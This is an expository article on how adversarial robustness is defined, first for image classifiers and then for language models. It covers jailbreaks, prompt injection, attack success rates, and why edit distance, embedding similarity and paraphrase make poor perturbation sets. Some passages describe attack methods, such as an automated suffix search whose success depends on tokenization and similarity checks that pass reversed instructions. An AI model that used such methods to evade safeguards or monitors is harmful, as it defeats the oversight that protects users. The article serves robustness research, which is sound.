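# Distance between texts and the threat model in language-model robustness

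## How robustness to small changes is defined for images

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers train it on labelled pictures and measure its accuracy on pictures kept out of the training. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that high accuracy does not guarantee correct labels after small changes to a picture. They altered the pixels of correctly labelled photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see a difference, and made the network give a wrong label that they had chosen. In one figure, the network labels every altered photograph "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

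Random noise does much less damage than alterations computed against a particular network. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Computed alterations with about a sixteenth of the strength reduced its accuracy to zero. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gives a now-standard example in which a model labels a photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence and, after an invisible alteration, "guacamole" with 99%. Nobody profits from that particular mistake, but it shows that a model can be nearly perfect on ordinary inputs and very poor on inputs that someone has chosen to defeat it.

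The same worry now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose input is text. Researchers working on images could agree on what counts as a small change, but there is no agreed equivalent for text. When a language model is called "robust", it is therefore often unclear which attacks that covers. Most of the vocabulary in the dispute over what counts as a small change to text comes from the work on images.

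### What a robustness claim has to state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness means nothing without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or a particular one. For example, the author of a computer virus only needs a detector to label the virus harmless. The attacker may have a full copy of the model, or may only be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

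A definition of robustness must limit what the attacker may do. An attacker who may submit any picture can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and then "dog" is the right answer. The limit is a perturbation set, the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for a given original. For images, this set usually comes from a norm bound, which limits the numerical size of the change.

A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. The customary bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that an attacker may change each value by at most 8. If the red value of one pixel is 200, the attacker may set it anywhere from 192 to 208, and may change all the other values by up to 8 at the same time. Setting that red value to 209 exceeds the bound,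 even if nothing else changes. With up to 17 options for each value, the number of permitted versions of one picture has almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all. Some attacks succeed with much smaller changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer with a shift the size of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

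Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole standard into one formula. Measured on *N* test pictures, it reads:

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Here *xᵢ* is one of the pictures, *yᵢ* is its correct label, and δ is a change from the permitted set *S*. The loss *L* grows as the output of a model with parameters θ moves away from the correct label. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change to that picture, and the sum, divided by *N*, averages this loss over all the pictures. If *L* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ρ is the share of pictures for which at least one permitted change produces an error, and the remaining share is the model's robust accuracy. The formula takes the worst case over changes but not over pictures,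 so a model with a robust accuracy of 70% still has three pictures in ten for which some permitted change produces an error.

### The two jobs of the norm bound

The bound does two separate jobs in this formula, and writers often run them together.

The bound on the size of the change stands in for a check that the correct answer has not changed. The formula compares the model's output on the altered picture with the original picture's label, which makes sense only if that label is still correct. To check this properly, a person would have to look at every altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues instead use a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", and the bound sets how near a point must be for its label to be copied.

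This definition also sets the same limit on changes for every attack and defence, which makes results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores CIFAR-10 classifiers at a limit of 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. An ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under attack. The best entry, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reaches 73.71%. Because the limit is the same for every entry, the rise from 44.04% to 73.71% measures progress on this one problem. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the 98 defended models at this limit are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended networks of matching or similar design.

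The common budget has held up better than the assumption that the correct answer stays the same within it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models trained for robustness still answered "3". They then examined a model with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range could alter its answer. Within that limit, they altered digits by hand until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with the people on 12% of these. The proof was correct, but the model made errors by keeping its original answer when the digit had changed.

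A better distance cannot easily fix this either. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance under which inputs with the same correct label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. With such a distance, anyone could label a new picture without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

A limit of 0.4 is very large, and a limit of 8/255 does less damage to the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated, from this small study, that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original label. If so, a score of 100% would be a fault, because the model would have to keep the original label on pictures that people label differently.

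### Why attacks, training and proofs depend on it

A norm bound lets computers search efficiently for the worst case. Pixel values are almost continuous, so an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every value, in one step, as far as the bound allows in the direction that raises the loss.

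They use simple arithmetic to explain why this works. Take a model that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. With 3,072 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 in size and an ε of 8/255, each shift adds only about 0.003, but the total moves by about 9.6, which can easily decide the label.

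Mądry and colleagues take many small steps instead of one. After each step, they reset any value that has passed the bound to the nearest allowed value, so a red value of 211 in the earlier example returns to 208. For some images, they restarted this search 100,000 times from random points and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search comes close to the true maximum. Adversarial training uses the same search during training. In each round, the developer attacks the current model and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the images the attack found.

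An explicit set also allows certificates, which are proofs that no input in the set changes the model's decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certification methods, distinguishes them from adversarial training, which gives only a score against known attacks and no guarantee.

Such a score is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and consider tests without them "of very limited utility". Past results support this view. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten proposed detection methods, then seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, then thirteen more that had appeared between 2018 and 2020. In his talk, Carlini describes a defence published at a leading security conference. The attack in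 its original evaluation had raised the model's accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the search ran in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. All of these results come from images, the setting where attacks are easiest to automate.

### The objection that the bound was a toy

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that shared what they call the standard rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it within a norm bound. Many of these papers cited security as their reason. Gilmer and colleagues did not dispute the mathematics, but they looked for a real attacker who fit these rules and found none. For comparison, they ranked attackers by freedom of action and looked for a real case of each.

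| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to slip past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
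| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the payload | Spam, computer viruses |
| No constraint on the input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The norm bound comes closest to the top row, the only row without a case. Papers often used the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could get the same result by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. The bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large change under any of the usual norms, yet hardly anyone will see it.

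Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its stated bound. When they altered only background pixels, leaving the digit plainly legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single straight line across the picture at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries. They pointed out that an attacker can also submit unaltered pictures and wait for a mistake, and that a defence which lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and had helped to introduce the bound in 2014, disagreed with the last point, arguing that an error an attacker can find and repeat at will matters more than a scattered one. Still, the paper records that he and his 2014 co-authors meant the bound as a toy problem that was easy to score. They hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems,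 but this had not happened by 2018.

Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow again a co-author, replied a year later. They grant that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness under it proves little about realistic attacks, but they argue that a model that isn't robust under it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of robustness "necessary" but "not sufficient" in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

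The "not sufficient" half is secure. Besides the background attack, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence. The study took four classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255 and generated pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. These pictures were built to expose disagreement, so the figures overstate the everyday gap. However, 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures also agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other (67.3% versus 81.3%).

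Robustness to small changes is said to be necessary because an attacker with more freedom can always make the small change as well. This is true of an attacker who uploads an image file, but not of one who puts a sticker on a stop sign and cannot adjust every pixel by 3%. The argument also assumes that the small change keeps the label. On the digits of Tramèr and colleagues it does not, so a classifier that agreed with people would fail the norm test. The argument is sound at 8/255 for an attacker who controls the file.

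### The terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot raise a token by 8/255, which is one reason the pixel bound does not translate directly to text. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give the harmful output anyway. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

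Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. The two shares can differ widely. An attack that works on one try in ten for every harmful request succeeds on 10% of attempts, but on 100% of requests if the attacker may keep trying.

Measuring a success rate also requires deciding what counts as success. For a classifier, this means comparing two labels, but for a chatbot, a judge has to decide whether an output is harmful. The judge can be a person but is more often another language model. Judges make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues note that many automated ones count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Each success rate also depends on a threat model, whether or not it is stated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that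 success rates obtained under different threat models cannot be compared directly. For example, a 5% rate for typed jailbreaks and a 5% rate for instructions hidden in web pages describe different risks.

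## How edit distance, semantic similarity and paraphrase fail

Text has many distances, and some of them are metrics in the strict sense. A metric is zero only between identical items, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. Researchers who work on text often complain that it has no measure of distance, which is not literally true. Belinkov and Glass (2018), for example, wrote in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that it is unclear how to measure the distance between an original text and an altered one, and that readers may notice even small alterations.

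The conditions for a metric are easy to meet. Tversky (1977) pointed out in *Features of Similarity* that a distance of 0 between identical objects and 1 between any two different ones meets them all. Applied to text, this metric puts a sentence as far from a misspelled copy of itself as from an unrelated text.

Text has no distance measure under which nearby texts always have the same correct answer. Consider a model that reads one sentence from a medical report and answers whether the drug is safe. If a measure treats two sentences as close although their correct answers differ, a model that is "robust" under that measure must get one of them wrong. A measure can also treat two sentences with the same correct answer as distant, which lets an attacker use a rewording that the robustness claim doesn't cover.

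Avoiding only one of these faults is easy. Under Tversky's 0-or-1 distance, any bound below 1 includes only the original text, so it never lets in a changed answer but also protects against nothing. A bound that includes all texts leaves nothing out and is equally useless. A good measure has to do well on both counts at the same bound, as 8/255 roughly does for small photographs.

### Edit distance

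The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes, and many researchers call it the Levenshtein distance. It is a true metric. A computer finds it by working through the beginnings of the two texts. Let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* characters of one text and the first *j* characters of the other:

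$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\;D(i,j-1)+1,\;\;D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

The three options are to delete a character, insert one, or match or substitute one. The term *c* is 0 if the two characters are the same and 1 if they differ. For "now" and "not", the first two letters agree, so *D(2, 2)* is 0. Deleting the "w" and then inserting a "t" takes two edits, as does inserting the "t" first. Substituting "t" for "w" takes 0 + 1 = 1 edit, which is the minimum.

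"The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" are one character edit apart but have opposite meanings. A faithful paraphrase of the first sentence, "Patients can now take the medicine without coming to harm", is at least 37 edits away from it, because it has 57 characters to the original's 20 and each insertion adds only one. A bound large enough to allow this paraphrase would also allow every text of up to 37 characters, since 37 edits are enough to turn the original into any of them. One such text is "The drug has killed eleven people".

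Lowering the bound on edit distance doesn't prevent changes in meaning, and raising it allows more of them. Even the smallest non-zero bound, one word edit, allows inserting "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. In images, the smallest non-zero pixel bound, one brightness level per value, cannot turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog.

If an attacker may use 26 lower-case letters and the space, 1,087 strings lie one edit away from "the drug is now safe". A computer can check all of them in moments, which is impossible for the permitted versions of even a small image. Most are misspellings that a reader would silently correct, and they leave the right answer unchanged. But the list also includes "the drug is not safe", "the drug is now safer" and "the rug is now safe". Because robustness depends on the worst case, the set is unusable if the right answer changes for even one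 string.

The same fault appears in tests of text-to-image models. Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs*, studied attacks that change one character of the description. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that such a change can turn one word into another, so that the model draws a different object, and lists pairs such as "bear" and "beer", "stop" and "shop", and "bananas" and "bandanas". A model that draws a beer when the description asks for a beer is correct, but a test that allows one edit counts this as a successful attack.

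Chanakya and colleagues therefore added a rule that an alteration must not create a new English word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the effect of this rule on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. They trained the caption network to treat a caption and its one-character alterations alike. Without the rule, accuracy at labelling ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the training taught the network to ignore the difference between words such as "bear" and "beer". With the rule, accuracy fell much less and the gain in robustness on text was similar. The badly chosen perturbation set made the model worse as well as distorting a score.

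The rule helps with single-letter changes, but it doesn't cover numerals, since changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" creates no new English word. It doesn't cover deletions either, since removing "not" and one space from "The drug is not safe" takes four edits and adds no new words. It also doesn't help with the faithful rewording, which is at least 37 edits away.

### Counting words or tokens

Many attacks change whole words, so their designers count the words changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that two replacements can count as equally large even if one means nearly the same as the original word and the other means the opposite. Counting tokens also makes the count depend on the model.

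A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens. Most language models use a method that joins frequent sequences of characters into single units, and the vocabulary differs between model families. A small change to the text can shift the cuts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that one extra space between a request and the text an attacker appends to it can produce a very different sequence of tokens.

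They also measured how much this matters, using an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when placed after a harmful request. They tested it with 50 harmful requests on a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, behind a filter for improbable text. When they made sure that the model read exactly the tokens the search had found, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of the requests. Without this check, the tokenizer could split the finished text differently, and the attack succeeded on 9.3% with the same budget. A claim such as "robust to two changed tokens" therefore covers different texts for models with different tokenizers, and a reader cannot tell how many tokens apart two texts are without knowing which tokenizer to use.

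Token budgets in research on jailbreaks are also much larger than one or two. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by asking the model to refuse and to explain the danger. The correct answer therefore changes within the perturbation set, and a detector that changes its verdict from "harmful" to "safe" may well be right. They argue from this example that no detector should be expected to hold its verdict against every addition of that length, and that some randomised defences score above 60% only because the search for attacks was too weak.

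### Semantic similarity

Counting edits ignores what the edits mean, so many researchers have tried to measure closeness of meaning instead. They use a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train encoders so that texts on similar matters get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors *u* and *v*:

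$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_nv_n}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

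A threat model built on semantic similarity lets the attacker submit any text that scores above some threshold against the original. The score often supplements a limit on edits. *ProTIP* (2024), a method for testing text-to-image models, makes random character edits and uses an encoder to keep only those that preserve the meaning. It gives changing "a red ball" to "a red bell" as an example of an edit to exclude.

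Sentences with opposite meanings tend to get high similarity scores. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that standard encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" a high cosine similarity. The two sentences share a topic and most of their words, which is mainly what the vectors reflect. A contradictory pair can even score higher than a harmless one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". They score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98, so a threshold that admits the harmless pair also admits the contradictory one.

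*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested software that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The software raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. One pair, which began "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", scored 0.9608. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the scores of altered and faithful rewrites overlapped almost entirely. The 56 altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, the average of the two success rates (alarms for changed meanings, no alarm for faithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The software did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming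 "should".

Frias attributes the failure to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it replaces most of its words. In the test material, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full restatements about 6%. Frias compared ten natural reversals with ten natural restatements on each of two tasks, using nine encoder set-ups. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, every reversal scored closer to its original than any restatement did. In those cases, any threshold loose enough to admit one restatement also admits all ten reversals.

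Frias notes that these results don't prove that encoders cannot detect negation. When reversals and restatements shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the restatement as closer in 79–90% of pairings, so at least good encoders capture some of the difference. A threshold is still hard to set, because the best cut-off typically moved by 0.264 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few, and an attacker chooses the wording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports clear gains on tests of negation after further training on artificial examples. But when Frias put the best-scoring encoder into the failed system, the result on separately written instructions was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. Frias's study is small (ten pairs per condition, labels from one person, one deployed system), so its exact figures may not carry over.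 Better encoders will probably narrow the gap, though an attacker can also target the encoder itself.

Cosine similarity also has a more formal defect. The usual distance derived from it, 1 minus the similarity, is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two points to be no greater than the total distance through a third. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the second is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and so is the distance from the second to the third. These add up to 0.586, but the distance from the first to the third is 1 − 0 = 1.

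This defect is easy to repair, but the repair helps very little. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) shows that the square root of that distance obeys the triangle inequality, and *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) reports that the angle between the vectors does too. With either one, the two steps in the example add up to at least the direct distance. But both rank pairs of texts in the same order as the cosine did, so the negated sentence about grants is still closer than the harmless variant. Frias found a pipeline that moved its vectors into a curved space before measuring, and proved that this also left the ranking unchanged. These distances are also metrics on vectors rather than on texts, since an encoder may give two different sentences the same vector.

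### Paraphrase

Another approach replaces the scale with a yes-or-no judgment of whether two texts have the same meaning, and lets the attacker submit any paraphrase of the original. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) describes the usual logical test: two texts are equivalent if a reader can infer each from the other. This relation would define an excellent perturbation set, because texts with exactly the same meaning should have the same correct answer.

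Exact paraphrases are hard to find. In "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains the argument. Words with the same meaning must apply to the same things, but "unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing and still differ in meaning. Goodman therefore required that compounds of the two words also apply to the same things, and "unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" do not. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail this test, because the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor description and not an unmarried-man description. A phrase like this can be built for any two expressions, so Goodman concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees.

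Under Goodman's test, the set of permitted paraphrases contains only the original text, as it does under Tversky's 0-or-1 distance. The trick behind this result can seem artificial, and Goodman accepted that some of these compounds are uninteresting. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" won't cause errors in a medical program, for example. But a strict definition still rules out that replacement, so to get a useful set, someone has to decide which differences in meaning don't matter.

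Linguists have defined paraphrase loosely. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) defines quasi-paraphrases as wordings with approximately the same meaning and sorts them into 25 types of change. Some are almost exact, such as "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat". Others alter the facts, such as replacing "Google bought YouTube" with "Google must buy YouTube" or "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". Two annotators judged ten examples of most types and accepted 95% of the synonym replacements, 80% of the changes from one modal verb to another and 70% of the replacements of an action by its possible result.

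Whether such a pair is harmless depends on the task. A program that sorts news by subject should put both "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" under business, but a program that answers whether the takeover has happened should give opposite answers for them. Swapping one sentence for the other can therefore be a fair attack on the first program but not on the second. Bhagat and Hovy expected the useful kinds of paraphrase to differ between applications, and *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that there is still no universally accepted definition of paraphrase. A fixed list of paraphrases, or an encoder trained once for all purposes, can't reflect these differences between tasks.

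Also, a paraphrase of a paraphrase is not always a paraphrase of the original. Tversky gave an example from ordinary similarity in 1977: Jamaica was like Cuba because they were neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica was not like Russia. Loose paraphrases behave in the same way. "Google must buy YouTube" may stand for "Google bought YouTube", which may stand for "Google is in talks to buy YouTube", but having to buy a company is different from being in talks to buy it. Bhagat and Hovy accept "about 25" as a paraphrase of "at least 23". If each replacement may raise a number by that proportion, nine replacements can more than double it, though no single one looks dishonest.

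A yes-or-no relation such as paraphrase does not limit how far a series of small changes can move a text. An attacker who keeps rewording the latest version can get a long way from the original even though each version passes as a paraphrase of the one before. For images, the triangle inequality does set a limit. Ten successive alterations of at most 8/255 per value can move a value by at most 80/255.

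This problem has come up in practice. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) produces extra training examples by linking paraphrases of paraphrases, but limits the length of the chains on the grounds that unlimited linking is too strong an assumption for noisy text. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups a language model's answers by meaning, using an automated version of the two-way inference test. Exact sameness of meaning carries through a chain, but the automated test sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order of the comparisons. The effect was too small to notice in that work, but the answers came from a model and weren't chosen to exploit the test's mistakes, as an attacker's would be.

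Comparing every candidate directly with the original, instead of relying on the chain, stops the drift, but each candidate then needs a fresh judgement from a person or from a model that makes errors of its own. This comparison also leaves out changes that aren't rewordings. For example, adding a string of random characters after "The drug is now safe" doesn't change the right answer, but definitions of paraphrase concern meaningful sentences and barely cover this case.

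| Measure | A change it lets in although the answer changes | A change it leaves out although the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | "now safe" to "not safe", at the smallest possible bound of one character | A faithful rewording at least 37 characters away |
| Semantic similarity | "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", at a score of 0.9608 | Restatements in fresh words, which often score below reversals |
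| Paraphrase | "In talks to buy" to "bought", if the question is whether the deal is done | Under a strict definition, every text except the original; under a loose one, random characters added at the end |

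## The view that robustness claims for language models are not well defined

If no measure of distance separates harmless changes to a text from harmful ones, existing claims of robustness may be unclear. Some of the researchers who set the standards for image classifiers argue that many such claims about language models have no definite meaning, because the field no longer has a precise problem to solve.

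Carlini made this case to AI safety researchers at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers working on images had a simple objective, that a model should give an altered picture its original label. A comparable rule for a chatbot might be that it must never explain how to build a bomb. Testing that rule by computer requires a function that equals 1 whenever an output contains such an explanation and 0 otherwise, and Carlini did not know how to write it. An automatic search for attacks also needs a score that improves gradually as the attack gets closer to success. Researchers therefore use a substitute, the probability that the answer begins with a phrase of agreement. A model can withstand every attack on this substitute and still give the explanation when someone asks in another way. Carlini expected papers that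 claim robustness "without being able to formally define what they mean".

When asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini thought it might, because an image classifier may take in a million continuous values, while a text has perhaps a thousand words, each one of about 100,000 possible tokens. (That still makes around 10<sup>5000</sup> texts, too many to try.) But he worried about testing, because he could find out within two days whether a defence for images worked, and he thought nobody in the world could do the same for a language model. If he was right, a defence might work without anyone being able to show it.

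### How the limit on the attacker disappeared

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued in 2025 that research on attacks and defences has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problem, which itself remains largely unsolved. They examined six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. In all six they found it hard to define success, and in five they found it hard to limit what the attacker may do.

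They argue that the right answer for an image classifier depends on the input, which is why researchers used the norm bound to keep the attacker near the original picture. For a jailbreak, the forbidden output is forbidden whatever the input, so there is no original whose answer the attacker has to preserve, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. Published attacks include role-play, gibberish strings, very long inputs and random alterations, and no common budget covers them all.

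The same reasoning extends to changes to the model itself. An attacker with a copy of a language model may retrain it or delete parts of it to obtain a harmful answer. Nobody studies this for image classifiers, because an attacker who can retrain a classifier can simply train it to be wrong.

Allowing every input is also too permissive. A user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The output is then harmful, but the user already had the text, so this reveals no new weakness. Some inputs therefore have to be ruled out, and Rando and colleagues find no accepted standard for which ones. Other researchers start from the same point but are more hopeful, because an output that is wrong for every input seems to require no measure of distance between texts.

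A robustness claim can be poorly defined even when the attacker's goal is exact. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker may want an AI agent to send a certain email, and anyone can check whether the agent sent it. But the range of possible attacks has no clear definition, because the attacker may plant the instruction in any document, in any wording, and may spread it over several steps of the agent's work.

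This affects defences as well as tests, because adversarial training and certificates need a stated perturbation set. Rando and colleagues write that developers of language models instead train on known attacks, train against disturbances of the model's internal values, screen text with separate classifiers, and randomly alter the input. They judge that none of these methods makes a system's security quantifiable in a well-defined way. A certificate for randomly altered text would partly address that objection, but only for the alterations it covers.

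### Goals and capabilities

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. They separate the attacker's goals, meaning the change in output that counts as a failure, from the attacker's capabilities, which cover knowledge of the system, limits on the input and computing effort. Their definition of robustness contains both. With slightly different symbols, it reads:

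$$w(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)}\; d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *C(x)* is the perturbation set around the input *x*, and *d*<sub>out</sub> measures how much the output changes. The value *w(x)* is the largest change that any input in *C(x)* can cause. Every successful attack gives a lower bound on *w(x)*, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

For an image classifier, *d*<sub>out</sub> is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. A chatbot's output is itself a text, so the lack of a good distance between texts is a problem on both sides of the formula. Schwinn and colleagues note that people or other models therefore have to judge the answers. A chatbot can also give many different answers to the same input, each with its own probability, so a full comparison has to cover the whole distribution of answers.

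They summarise how the field has changed as follows.

| | Research on image classifiers | Research on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Clear, such as a wrong label | Entangled with the question of how a model ought to behave |
| Automatic attacks | Generally reliable | Weak |
| Test data | Standard collections | Collections that mix different notions of harm |
| Access to the model | Usually full, with public code | Often only through a company's service |
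| Limits on the input | Workable but incomplete | None |
| Testing framework | Standard | Differs from paper to paper |

The entry "none" applies to jailbreak research, though by 2025 some of that work required fluent text. Researchers who attack text classifiers have long used limits such as edit distance, which have the faults already described.

Some collections of harmful requests include requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. Such a model gets a worse robustness score for complying with these requests, even though it complies without any attack. The score therefore reflects both how stable the model is under attack and what its developer chose to forbid.

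Image researchers could check a robustness test by letting the attacker change a picture without limit. Every defence should then fail, so if one survives, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues report that this check does not carry over to language models, where attacks are so weak that even unlimited ones often failed without considerable manual work. A low attack success rate may therefore come from a strong defence or a poor attack, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that outsiders will correct the errors. Researchers eventually broke more than 50 image defences from leading conferences, but similar work on language models takes far more time and computing.

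### Two defences with a 5% success rate

A single number can leave much of a robustness claim unspecified. Suppose two papers each present a defence for a chatbot and report "5% attack success", based on 10 successful attacks in a test of 200 harmful requests.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | The request followed by up to 20 extra tokens | Any fluent rewording of the request |
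| What the attacker knows | Everything, including a full copy of the model | Only the model's answers |
| Tries per request | 1 | 100 |
| A request counts as a success if | The single answer is harmful | At least one of the 100 answers is harmful |

The number of tries is the easiest difference to analyse. If each try on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

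$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Paper A's result is compatible with a 5% chance of success on every request, in which case 100 tries would break 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%, of the requests. It is equally compatible with 10 requests that always succeed and 190 that never do, in which case 100 tries would still break only 5%. Paper B's result is ambiguous in the other direction, since one try per request would have given a rate somewhere between 0.05% and 5%.

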